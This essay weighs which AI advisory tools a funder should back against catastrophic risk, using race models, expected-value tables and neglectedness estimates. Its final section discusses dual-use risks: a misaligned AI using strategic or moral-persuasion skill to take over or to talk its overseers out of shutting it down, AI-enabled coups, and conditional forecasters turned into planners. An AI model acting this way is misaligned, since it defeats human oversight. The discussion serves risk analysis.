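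The last two columns are less encouraging. Once the rival has accelerated, joining in gains a country 16 whether c is 10 or 20, because the country bears that loss either way and c cancels out. Tan (2025) builds a model around this cancellation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If the race is already under way and the winner takes nearly everything, as Tan assumes, rational players deploy AI even when they expect to lose by it, and a bigger potential catastrophe doesn't deter them. Tan expects that smaller disasters wouldn't slow the race either. Under these assumptions, better advice about the danger would remove almost none of the risk from racing.

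Tan's result depends on the assumption that holding back does not affect the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume instead that the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research, so the leader can reduce it by pausing. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are stable, and at high levels only restraint is. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their newest capabilities from each other.

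Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise find that pausing serves a state's own interest once the cost of losing control of AI is high enough, and point out that leaders act on the cost they perceive. In one scenario that complicates an adviser's job, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

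A macrostrategy tool that studied what winning is worth could help a country in a race more than another estimate of the chance of disaster, and might work where advice about the danger fails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racers underestimate the risks and may also overestimate what they would win, since the winner would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage. If the loser's payoff in the example is 90 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating falls from 16 to 2, even against a rival who has already accelerated. A fairly small extra loss from haste would then be enough to make care the better choice.

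These are simple models with two players and payoffs that the modellers chose. They identify beliefs that could matter but can't show what share of the real risk comes from incentives. So we can't infer from them that advice is useless, or that it would halve the risk.

### From a decision to a number

A chooser can estimate the stakes of an advisory tool in four steps:

1. Name a decision that the tool would inform.
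2. Estimate R, the difference in the chance of catastrophe between a bad choice and a good one.
3. Estimate m, the share of R that comes from misjudgement, as opposed to incentives or malice.
4. Estimate h, the chance that the people who decide will heed the advice.

Good advice could then remove R × m × h of the risk. For example, if a decision controls 2 percentage points of risk (R), half of it due to misjudgement (m), and the deciders have a 20% chance of listening (h), good advice could remove 0.2 percentage points.

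This product assumes the advice is right. If the advice is sometimes wrong, the chooser can calculate the value of information, which is how much better the decision-maker expects to do with the advice than without it.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 4% chance that a new model is dangerous (all the figures are invented). Releasing a dangerous model would cause 100 units of harm. Delaying the release would lose 5 units of benefits but give the developer time to remove the danger. Immediate release has an expected loss of 0.04 × 100 = 4, which is less than 5, so without advice the regulator allows it. The regulator would delay only if the chance of danger were above 5%.

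| Tool | Dangerous models it flags | Safe models it flags | Expected loss | Value of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4 | – |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Good | 80% | 10% | 1.44 | 2.56 |
| Weak | 60% | 50% | 4 | 0 |

With the perfect tool, the regulator delays only dangerous models, at an expected cost of 0.04 × 5 = 0.2. The good tool issues a warning 12.8% of the time, and a quarter of its warnings are correct. That is far above 5%, so the regulator delays after each warning. The tool also misses a dangerous model 0.8% of the time, which makes the expected loss

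0.128 × 5 + 0.008 × 100 = 1.44.

A warning from the weak tool raises the estimated chance of danger from 4% to about 4.8%, but the regulator still allows the release, so the advice is worth nothing.

Competition can raise the standard of proof needed to justify a delay. Suppose the company makes the decision itself and would lose 30 units by delaying, because rivals would take its customers. It will delay only if the chance of danger is above 30%. A warning from the good tool puts the chance at 25%, so the company releases the model anyway. The tool was worth 2.56 to the regulator but is worth nothing to the company. A perfect tool would still be worth 2.8, so competition doesn't make all advice useless. This assumes that the company cares about all 100 units of harm. If it expected to bear fewer than 30 of them, it wouldn't delay even if it were certain of the danger.

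Useful advice can also increase catastrophic risk. If the regulator had started at 6%, it would have delayed the model without advice, and the risk would have been zero. With the good tool, the regulator would have approved most models, saving 3.09 units on average, but it would also have approved a dangerous model 1.2% of the time. A funder who cares mainly about catastrophe should therefore favour giving the tool to decision-makers who would otherwise go ahead.

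### The risks that experts rate highest

To estimate R, a chooser needs some idea of which risks are large. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put 24 AI risks to 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which participants give anonymous ratings, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, first if companies and governments carry on as they are and then if they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

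| Risk | Carrying on as now | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Catastrophe" here includes any event that causes more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or harm of similar scale to something like democracy. That threshold is much lower than the death of a large share of humanity. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The Delphi percentages therefore can't serve as values of R for an existential catastrophe.

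The order of the risks is more useful than the percentages, though the margins of error overlap. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and many may have taken part because they were worried. They rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of people rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

The gap between the two columns roughly indicates how much sensible action could achieve. Practical efforts remove about 44% of the estimated risk from dangerous capabilities and 58% of the risk from competition. Those reductions are similar to Finnveden's halving, but they come from better actions, and misjudgement is only one reason people fail to act. Saeri and colleagues emphasise that a developer that slows down also bears the losses itself, while everyone shares the benefit. The study also did not cover which efforts would work.

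The argument from mistakes fits some of these risks better than others. Weapons and cyberattacks involve people who intend harm, so better advice would have to help the companies and governments that could stop them. People who centralise power may also be doing so knowingly rather than by mistake.

### What each domain could change

The following estimates are invented, and R refers to the stricter kind of catastrophe:

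| Domain | Decision | R (percentage points) | m | h | Risk removed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Whether a company or regulator releases a particular model | 1 | 40% | 30% | 0.12 |
| Governance policy analysis | Which rules a legislature applies to every developer | 3 | 30% | 15% | 0.135 |
| Macrostrategy | Whether leading states and companies let AI take over AI research | 5 | 50% | 5% | 0.125 |
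| Moral philosophy | Which digital minds get lasting legal protection | 2 | 60% | 5% | 0.06 |
| Decision analysis | How much evidence of safety a regulator demands before release | 1 | 20% | 30% | 0.06 |

The first three results are too close to rank. If the chance of heeding macrostrategy advice were 10% instead of 5%, macrostrategy would be well ahead. The rows also overlap, because a good law and a good release decision might prevent the same disaster. Adding them up would therefore count some of the benefit twice.

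Advice about the broadest decisions may be the least likely to be followed. A safety team can persuade one company to delay one model, but a slowdown in AI research needs several companies or governments to act together. In Abraham and colleagues' model, restraint becomes stable only when both countries believe the danger outweighs the prize. If each country independently has a 30% chance of accepting the advice, the chance that both accept it is only 9%. A tool that both countries trusted could raise that chance.

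The amount of risk that better advice could remove is hardest to estimate in moral philosophy. A moral catastrophe might kill nobody, for instance if humanity built permanent institutions on a mistaken view of which beings matter morally. The Delphi study doesn't help with this estimate, because its severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems and the researchers left AI welfare out of their main comparisons. Finnveden expects strong AI to improve moral deliberation partly by predicting which ways of deliberating would go wrong and partly by uncovering the factual disagreements behind moral ones. Both tasks are largely factual, so a good forecasting tool might deliver some of the benefit.

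Decision analysis scores low here because it mostly applies to decisions that the other domains also inform. Its own contribution is to prevent errors in combining their inputs, such as overlooking a delay that would lose 5 units but avoid an expected loss of 25.

### Whether anyone listens

The chance that leaders heed advice is probably the least well-supported number in the table. The Axios survey of American policymakers doesn't show how often AI changed a decision. Comparable figures for executives, or for how often leaders act on forecasts, are hard to find. Some well-known cases are discouraging. 80,000 Hours points out that institutions ignored climate scientists for decades and responded badly to early warnings about COVID-19. OpenAI also released Astra despite its testers' doubts.

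Human forecasting has spread slowly even though superforecasters have a good record. De Neufville thinks this is partly because decision-makers don't know what to do with a single probability. They also need to know why something is likely, what would make it less likely, and how the alternatives compare. A human panel is often too slow and expensive to answer all of that, whereas an AI can keep answering for as long as the user has questions.

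Finnveden has a different explanation, but admits to not knowing much about the history. Forecasting methods are useful, but they don't let an outsider easily beat an experienced professional who doesn't use them, and professions are slow to change their habits. Finnveden expects AI forecasting to be adopted more easily, because developers already measure AI performance numerically, so scoring an AI's forecasts requires little cultural change. AI will also eventually have so many other advantages over human experts that organisations will have strong incentives to use it anyway.

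The second reason may take a while to apply to decisions with serious consequences. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a broad set of fields in which the prediction tools in use are decades behind the state of the art, largely because of safety concerns. This caution is sometimes justified, because heeding advice helps only if the advice is good. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

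Officials seem to be adopting chatbots much faster than that, judging by the one-year rise in the Axios survey. But asking a chatbot for background is a much smaller step than delaying a product worth billions of dollars because of an AI forecast.

A tool's backers can improve the chances that people will heed it by getting commitments early. Finnveden suggests that people may be keener to invest in a new method while they still expect it to support their beliefs, and may oppose it once they learn that it doesn't. In the worked example, the regulator could announce, before any model is ready, that it will delay every release that the tool rates as more than 5% likely to be dangerous. A company that had accepted this rule would find it harder to dismiss the tool if its own model later got a warning.

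## Timing and neglectedness: what extra effort would bring forward

A regulator that promises to follow a tool's warnings needs the tool to be ready when a model comes up for release. Extra effort can finish the tool earlier, but probably not by much if other people are already building it as fast as they can. Timing and neglectedness are therefore best considered together, since the value of extra effort is the number of months gained multiplied by the importance of the decisions people make in those months.

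Suppose a tool that compares treaty drafts would by default be good enough in June 2028, and extra money would bring it forward six months, to December 2027. Suppose also that good advice to the negotiators would remove 0.2 percentage points of catastrophic risk. With these invented figures, the value of the extra money depends on the date of the treaty:

| When states settle the treaty | Chance that the six months matter | Risk removed (percentage points) |
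|---|---|---|
| Between January and May 2028 | 100% | 0.2 |
| June 2030 | 0% | 0 |
| Any time in the five years from December 2027, each month equally likely | 10% | 0.02 |

Negotiators in 2030 would have the tool even without the extra effort. The last row is the most realistic because nobody knows when such talks will happen, and that uncertainty reduces the value of the speed-up by nine-tenths.

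The treaty may also never happen. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was too different from the ones AI forecasters have been shown to answer well. That may be right, but it is also convenient for a supporter. Multiplying the table's 0.02 by a 2% chance of a treaty reduces it to 0.0004. A funder might apply a smaller discount, because negotiators' mistakes are one reason treaties fail, and a good tool could prevent some of those mistakes.

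People also take time to adopt a tool. If officials need four months to approve it, the extra money helps only with decisions made between April and October 2028, which is too late for talks that end in February.

Speeding up a tool is a safer investment when the decisions it informs recur. If a company decides on a major release every two months, a tool that arrives six months early can inform three extra decisions, whenever those six months fall. A funder who is unsure about dates therefore has some reason to prefer tools for recurring decisions, even if each one matters less than a decision about a treaty.

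### Decisions with dates

Some decisions are only weeks away. On 3 December 2026, American officials met six companies that have signed the Trump administration's AI accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, and committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Deciding what the auditor should look for calls for governance policy analysis, and deciding how much evidence of safety to demand calls for decision analysis. A tool started now will almost certainly miss both dates, but it could help when the companies revise their standards.

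The US government repeatedly reviews new AI models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. An executive order in June requested access up to 30 days before a wider release, down from 90 in a draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Compliance is voluntary, and the order covers only models above a classified threshold.

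A reviewer in that position needs both a forecast of misuse and an analysis of the options within 30 days. Careful human work can take longer. METR's study of Anthropic's data lasted about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic probably finished training two more internal models in that time, judging by the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An AI adviser that takes an afternoon could therefore be useful even if it were somewhat worse than METR. But a company may have been using a model for its own research long before the 30 days begin.

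Outsiders may find it hard to advise on the review system. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the arrangement as licensing in practice and asks which models it covers and who has access to the framework. A policy tool can't compare a rule with its alternatives if the user has no copy of the rule, so the obvious first users are the officials who have one.

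The largest decision with a rough date is how far to let AI take over AI research. It mainly requires macrostrategy, along with forecasting to estimate how much time is left. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has met its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October, the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

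METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it is not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes these findings and an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Todd extends a trend in one company's data, and such trends often change.

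If a macrostrategy tool would by default be ready in June 2028, it would arrive after OpenAI's date and both of Todd's. Developing it six months faster would bring it to December 2027, three months before OpenAI's date but about six months after Claude would have begun leading research in Todd's extrapolation. Developing it a full year faster would make it ready just in time for all three dates. A funder who finds Todd's dates plausible should therefore favour tools that could be useful within months, even in a rough form.

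### Can moral philosophy wait?

One argument for leaving moral philosophy until last is that people who survive the arrival of powerful AI can spend centuries correcting their moral mistakes, with help from AI much better than today's. Philosophers sometimes call such a period of careful thought the long reflection. Extinction would make it impossible, so on this view a funder should first pay for tools that help people survive.

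The argument is convincing for many questions. Nobody has to decide this decade how to divide up distant galaxies, or whether a large population of moderately happy people is better than a small population of very happy ones. The argument is weaker for decisions that people are already making.

AI companies choose values whenever they train a model. For instance, they have to decide what it should do when a user asks how to vote or what is right. Alexander observes that most companies aim for neutrality, and mostly approves. But because people are handing over so much of their thinking to AI systems, Alexander expects they will eventually need those systems to have opinions. Alexander warns that if nobody plans for this, the opinions will be those of the companies, the governments that regulate them, or whatever mob can threaten a boycott.

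Less political choices raise similar problems. The Cosmos Institute, which gives small grants to AI projects, is funding research on whether AI favours the values its users state or the habits they show. Someone who says they want to read more but spends every evening watching videos could get quite different help depending on which the AI favours. A company's AI product treats such people one way or the other even if the company has never considered the question.

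A company can usually correct a mistake of this kind in its next model, but that becomes harder if AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. OpenAI's research organisation already logs 3.1 days of agent work for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security. If models came to select training data and grade later models, a mistaken value could pass from one generation to the next without any person choosing it. This is conjecture, and agents still rarely do high-level planning, according to the same article.

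Decisions about how to treat AI systems are also hard to put off. Forethought describes two opposite mistakes: handing the universe over to digital minds that are not conscious, and failing to treat digital minds with the moral seriousness they deserve. Both could be permanent, but even a temporary version of the second would do irreversible harm. If the copies of a model can suffer, and a company runs millions of them for ten years before anyone finds out, no later law could undo that suffering.

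How much this matters depends on how likely a choice made now is to become permanent. Call that chance L. Suppose an early moral-philosophy tool raises the chance of choosing correctly by 4 percentage points, and a permanent mistake would cost a quarter of the future's value. The tool is then worth

L × 0.04 × 0.25

of that value. If L is 5%, the tool is worth 0.05% of the future. A tool that cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about twice as much. If L is 20%, the moral-philosophy tool is worth 0.2% and comes out ahead. All of these numbers are invented, and the value of L is the real disagreement. People who expect institutions to stay flexible should defer most moral philosophy, and people who expect AI to fix a set of values in place within a decade shouldn't.

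Choosing reversible options is an easier way to reduce L than solving ethics. For example, a company can store an old model instead of deleting it, and a legislature can give a law on AI rights an expiry date. Such choices require governance policy analysis more than moral theory, though someone has to notice that a moral question is at stake.

Deferral also relies on later AI being good at philosophy. Wei Dai's worry that philosophical skill will lag behind technical skill applies here too. If nobody finds a way to tell sound philosophy from persuasive philosophy, the advisers meant to take over after the transition may be no better than today's. So work on evaluating AI philosophy is what people who want to defer everything else have most reason to fund now.

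### Who already pays

Short-range forecasting is the least neglected of the five domains. According to the Hindustan Times article, four start-ups that competed in the latest Metaculus Cup had raised more than $15 million between them. One of them, FutureSearch, had made 6% since June on $100,000 by betting on Kalshi, a prediction market. A developer at another start-up, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months.

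Alexander reports a rare measurement of what this effort achieves. Most AI forecasters are ordinary models inside a scaffold, a program that guides the model through a long research process. Metaculus found that a model with a good scaffold forecasts as well as a model without one will nine months later. Several people in the field told Alexander that this was an underestimate. But that gain came from the whole field, so one more funder would add only a fraction of it, especially since one person working alone beat all four start-ups.

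Traders pay for forecasts they can bet on, which leaves large gaps. They have little reason to pay for forecasts of whether civilisation will end, because nobody could collect the winnings, or of events in 2050, because a bet would tie up their money for decades. An AI company deciding whether to go ahead with a release needs forecasts of what would happen if it did, but traders can't win a bet on that if the company decides against it. Preseen's developer told Alexander that the easy money on Kalshi was gone, so traders may spend less on forecasting tools from now on. Or they may spend more, because rivals with similar AI systems have begun competing for what remains.

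Businesses will probably pay for decision analysis too. Alexander expects firms to ask AI forecasters how much a new product line will make, and political consultants to ask whether an advertisement will help a candidate. A tool that compares product lines could also compare release options with fairly little extra work. But the company buying the tool has little reason to fully count harm to outsiders, so a funder could add most by building versions for regulators.

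In governance policy analysis, the AI accord creates a market for help in following its rules, since signatories have to hire auditors and show that they comply. Companies have much less reason to pay for a tool that might recommend stricter rules, so that work falls to governments and charities.

The American government spends very little on the nearest equivalent, a Commerce Department centre that tests models but does not build advisory tools. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* (November 2026). It hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned a few months later, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It is still the most obvious American customer for advice on releases.

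The AI companies' own spending makes that budget look tiny. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, so the centre's whole budget would buy what about 17 of those researchers use. (OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own models.)

Macrostrategy and moral philosophy depend on a few charitable funders and universities. Comparable spending totals are hard to find, but the Cosmos Institute's latest round of grants gives a rough picture of what small grants support. Of its 80 projects, 40 are on human autonomy, 33 are on truth-seeking and seven come from an Oxford seminar on philosophy and AI. One of the seven tests whether panels of debating AI systems contain any moral diversity. None of the 80 descriptions mentions macrostrategy or humanity's long-run future. The institute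 did not publish the size of the grants, and other funders may well cover what it leaves out.

Extra money won't necessarily speed up work on an underfunded tool by much. If developers of AI for moral philosophy can't tell better philosophy from more persuasive arguments, an extra million dollars could make their tool more persuasive without improving its philosophy. The estimates below are guesses that allow for this. They start from Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's view that extra effort brings forward hard-to-sell tools the most.

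| Domain | Who pays already | What they leave undone | Months one funder might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, up to a year ahead | Traders, start-ups | Little | 0–1 |
| Forecasting, further ahead or about actions nobody takes | A few research funders | Most of the testing | 3–9 |
| Governance policy analysis | Companies with rules to follow, some agencies | Comparing rules that would bind the payer | 2–6 |
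| Macrostrategy | A few charities | Nearly everything | 3–12 |
| Moral philosophy | Universities, small grants | Ways to tell good answers from bad | 0–12 |
| Decision analysis | Businesses | Versions that count harm to outsiders | 1–3 |

Forecasting has two rows because its two parts differ more from each other than most domains differ from one another. A funder who dismissed all forecasting as crowded would miss the part that matters most for catastrophic risk.

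### Work that keeps its value

Faster AI development also makes tools faster to build, which reduces the benefit of starting early. Suppose a policy tool takes a team 12 months to build today, but AI agents will double the team's speed a year from now. A team that starts now finishes in month 12, and a team that waits a year finishes in month 18, so starting now gains six months. If the agents make the team four times as fast, starting now gains only three months.

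Some work takes just as long however good AI agents become. For example, a project might spend a year recording how a group of officials reach their decisions, so that developers can later train a tool on the records. Starting that project a year later delays the result by a full year. Forethought recommends this kind of project for that reason, and suggests collecting human judgements about what wise decisions look like and recording researchers' internal discussions in fields that somebody may later want to automate.

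Finnveden's 2024 essay describes two ways early work can become worthless. One is the bitter lesson, AI researchers' name for the observation that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. For example, a forecasting program might make its model find a base rate, list reasons for and against, and then adjust, always in that order. Finnveden expects better models to choose their own steps, which would make the program useless. Forethought's appendices give the similar example of early translation software, which deep learning replaced.

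Companies also do the same work with far more money. Finnveden advises against working on agents that can pursue longer tasks, or on training models with synthetic data, because every AI company already wants both.

One of Finnveden's favourite projects in the 2024 essay is using AI to write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions. Others have since begun doing this, and a program now generates half of the questions on ForecastBench. The idea was evidently good, but a funder who took it up today would add little.

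The essay also proposed preparing dated text and models for testing long-range forecasting on past events, and this project is still open. In April 2026, Forethought still believed that this kind of data infrastructure might be the most useful near-term investment in forecasting. It is likely to stay neglected because traders, who care about next month's events, have little use for it.

Work that soon becomes obsolete can still be worth funding. A scaffold that a new model makes redundant in nine months is valuable if someone has to make an important decision in month five. Finnveden adds that its builders will have skills they can apply to later models, and that an early demonstration might persuade AI companies and governments to invest. Finnveden is only somewhat convinced by the last point, because officials may judge AI by their general impression of how clever it is, whatever a specialised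 demonstration shows.

According to Forethought, these tools were limited two years ago mainly by the quality of the underlying models. Today, the limit is more often that nobody has put in the effort to build them. As AI takes over the building, Forethought expects the limits to become computing power, trust, and ground truth.

If computing power becomes the limiting factor, small funders will struggle to build the best tools. At OpenAI's list prices, $3 million buys as much computing power as five of its median researchers use in a year. A foundation with that budget might achieve more by persuading an AI company or a government to use some of its computing power for AI advice. Forethought also suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which is cheaper than building competing ones.

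Trust takes calendar time to earn. A tool that begins publishing forecasts in January 2027 would have a 14-month record by March 2028, the date OpenAI has given for an automated researcher. A better tool that AI agents built in a week in February 2028 would have almost no record, apart from tests on past events. Officials might reasonably prefer the older tool, so an early version can be worth releasing even if it is mediocre, despite the danger of trust lock-in. Forethought doubts that holding back would help, because some tool will be first anyway, and careful developers who stay out would leave that position to less careful ones.

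More money and faster programming do least to solve the lack of ground truth, meaning a reliable way to tell whether a tool's answers are right. Developers can pay people to judge the answers, but human judgement becomes relatively more expensive as AI makes everything else cheaper. Forethought therefore wants researchers to look for training methods that improve a model's reasoning without constant human grading, as self-play did for Go programs. Such a method might improve models a great deal before they could invent it themselves.

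This limit should matter least for short-range forecasting and most for macrostrategy and moral philosophy. Forethought also worries that people will adopt tools for such conceptual work too readily, before anyone has a good way to judge whether they help. If so, bringing an AI philosopher forward by six months could do more harm than good, so the first money in those domains should probably go to evaluation.

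## Dual-use risk: who else gains from better advice

A tool that arrives in time and gives good advice can still increase catastrophic risk, because people other than its intended users also gain from it. This can happen in three ways.

People can use AI advice to seize or abuse power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts in skills that could help a small group take over a country, including strategic planning and persuasion as well as weapons development and hacking.

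A misaligned AI can use the same skill against its overseers. In the essay on AI for epistemics, Finnveden compares what developers can learn from an AI with what the AI knows and could use for its own goals. An AI trained to predict the stock market might develop powerful ideas about how the world works, while its developers would see only the predicted prices. Suppose a model has 100 units of useful knowledge and its developers can draw on 60. A project that raises these figures to 110 and 80 narrows the gap from 40 to 30. One that raises them to 130 and 80 improves the advice just as much but widens the gap to 50. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, expects work on forecasting and strategy tools to narrow the gap somewhat, though without full confidence, because models already pick up a basic understanding of these subjects in their initial training and part of the work goes into drawing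 it out.

The work can also speed up dangerous AI development by giving AI systems skills useful in AI research or by attracting more money to the industry.

### Understanding and building

Finnveden suspects that it is safer to make AI better at understanding the world than at building new technology. New technologies can cause accidents, including an AI takeover, and the wrong people can misuse them, whereas better understanding could help to prevent both. This is useful to a funder only if extra effort can advance understanding without advancing building equally. Finnveden gives four reasons to think so:

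- People who build technology usually find out sooner and more clearly whether something works.
- Precise mathematical models are usually easier to make, and more helpful, in technology.
- Technology divides into specialised parts, while understanding the world requires combining messy information from many fields.
- Understanding is more political, so people who work on it have to correct more for bias.

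Methods for supervising AI on work that people can't easily check should therefore help understanding most, since builders can often just run a test.

Finnveden concedes exceptions to all four. Short-range forecasting, for instance, has better feedback than much engineering, and decision analysis relies on precise mathematics. Macrostrategy and moral philosophy fit the pattern best. Because they lack feedback, work in them is hard to verify, but progress is also less likely to help anyone build a dangerous technology.

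But the distinction does not protect against someone who uses better understanding to gain power with existing technology. A would-be autocrat may not need a new weapon if an adviser can work out which generals would not resist a coup.

### Forecasts of AI experiments

In AI research, understanding AI is hard to separate from building it. AI agents can propose many more experiments than there is computing power to run, so a model that predicts the results saves computing power. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model choose 24 experiments on training a small language model. Giving it records of earlier experiments in the same set-up made the best improvement it found 15.8% larger, and giving it records from other set-ups made it 11.6% larger.

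Models can do some of this without records. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether an idea would help or hurt 82% of the time. They estimate that its top-ranked idea would, on average, improve on an average idea by about 70% as much as the best idea would.

A forecaster trained on world affairs would probably be little help in choosing experiments. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that after training, models' calibration carried over to new subjects but their ability to rank hypotheses did not. Calibration alone hardly helps anyone choose an experiment. Suppose a model predicts gains of 1, 2 and 3 points from three experiments, and the true gains are 2, 4 and 6. Doubling the predictions would correct them, but the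 experiments would stay in the same order.

Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models, and the weakest one with records ranked experiments better than the strongest one without them. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model to predict which of two research ideas would do better. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. AI companies have many records of their own experiments and strong reasons to train such models themselves. A funder can avoid much of the danger by leaving AI experiments out of a tool's training data. The tool could still forecast when AI will reach a milestone, which the company in the release case needs to know.

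*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) suggests that training forecasters on a very large scale may improve their ability to reason about uncertainty, seek information efficiently and update beliefs correctly. Strong forecasting requires all three, and they are long-standing problems in the pursuit of general intelligence. The suggestion is more a hope (or, for someone worried about AI, a fear) than a finding, since the paper only found that calibration carried over.

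Other advisory tools have even less connection to AI research. Forethought argues that a peripheral application, such as a negotiation tool, can affect the pace of AI only by adding to the hype, which speeds AI up, or by drawing talented people away from other AI work, which slows it down. The net effect is probably very small. For tools that speed up AI, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against the loss of preparation time.

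Suppose, using invented figures, that a $3 million project lowers catastrophic risk by 0.02 percentage points, and that each month less to prepare for powerful AI raises it by 0.2 points. Bringing powerful AI forward by a tenth of a month, or about three days, would then cancel the project's benefit. If the industry spends $30 billion a year on research, $3 million is a ten-thousandth of that and buys less than an hour of progress. To cancel its benefit, the project would have to speed up AI more than 80 times as much as the same money spent on average research. A new training method might do that, but a better interface for comparing treaties almost certainly wouldn't.

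### What each domain offers to the wrong user

The main concern with forecasting is that people will use it to gain an advantage over others. Hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts, according to a founder of the start-up Preseen in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A fund that beats the market mostly takes money from other traders, which is rarely catastrophic. Military advantage is more dangerous, because a government that can predict a rival's reactions much better than the rival can predict the government's may start a conflict it would otherwise have avoided. The same founder worries that Russia or China may have better systems.

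A policy analysis tool that predicts which version of a safety law will pass can also help a company's lobbyists find an amendment that would quietly weaken it. This misuse is hard to police because much of it is legal. *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that some steps towards seizing power look just like ordinary lobbying, and that an AI may be unable to recognise the pattern within a single session. It also notes that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. A leader with a tool to find those powers and cheap AI labour to exercise them could enforce the law selectively against opponents.

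Macrostrategy is the most worrying of the five because both people and AI systems could use it to take power. Good advice on which alliances to form, which deals to make and when to act would help anyone trying to do this. Wei Dai, who favours making AI better at strategy, concedes in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* that this could backfire if AI systems near human level are misaligned, because it would make a takeover easier for them.

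The danger in moral philosophy is persuasion, and the actor most likely to exploit it may be a misaligned AI. An AI that knows which moral arguments people find convincing could persuade its overseers that it would be wrong to restrict it or shut it down. They couldn't simply dismiss the argument, because it might be correct. Finnveden wants AI to be much better at persuading people of true claims than of claims in general. In 2024, Finnveden cited a test in which models did seem significantly better at persuading people of the truth. That is encouraging, but the test covered factual claims, and there is no agreed list of true moral claims to use in a similar test.

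Decision analysis could speed up military decisions, which might cause a disaster that nobody intended. Suppose a government has 30 hours to respond to what looks like a rival's mobilisation. Its staff need 20 hours to compare the options, which leaves 10 to check whether the mobilisation is real. A tool that compares the options in one hour leaves 29 for checking, which makes a mistaken war less likely. But if the rival also plans faster and could attack within five hours, only four hours are left for checking, and a mistaken war becomes more likely. The outcome depends on what both sides do with the time they save, which the tool's developer can't control.

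### Planning as a dangerous skill

80,000 Hours raises the objection that AI systems which excel at planning could disempower humanity, and that work on forecasting might improve their planning. The connection is quite direct. A planner can score each possible action a by

Σ P(outcome | do(a)) × value of the outcome

and pick the action with the highest score. The probabilities are the conditional forecasts that the AI company needs for its release decision. Anyone could connect a good conditional forecaster to a program that asks about 10,000 possible actions, add a goal, and have a planner. So the part of forecasting that markets neglect, and that matters most for catastrophic risk, is also the part most useful to a dangerous agent.

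80,000 Hours replies that developers can choose safer applications, such as fact-checking, and that some speed-up of dangerous capabilities could be worth accepting if the tools help enough. Fact-checking does look safer, but it would not help the company predict the effects of releasing the model.

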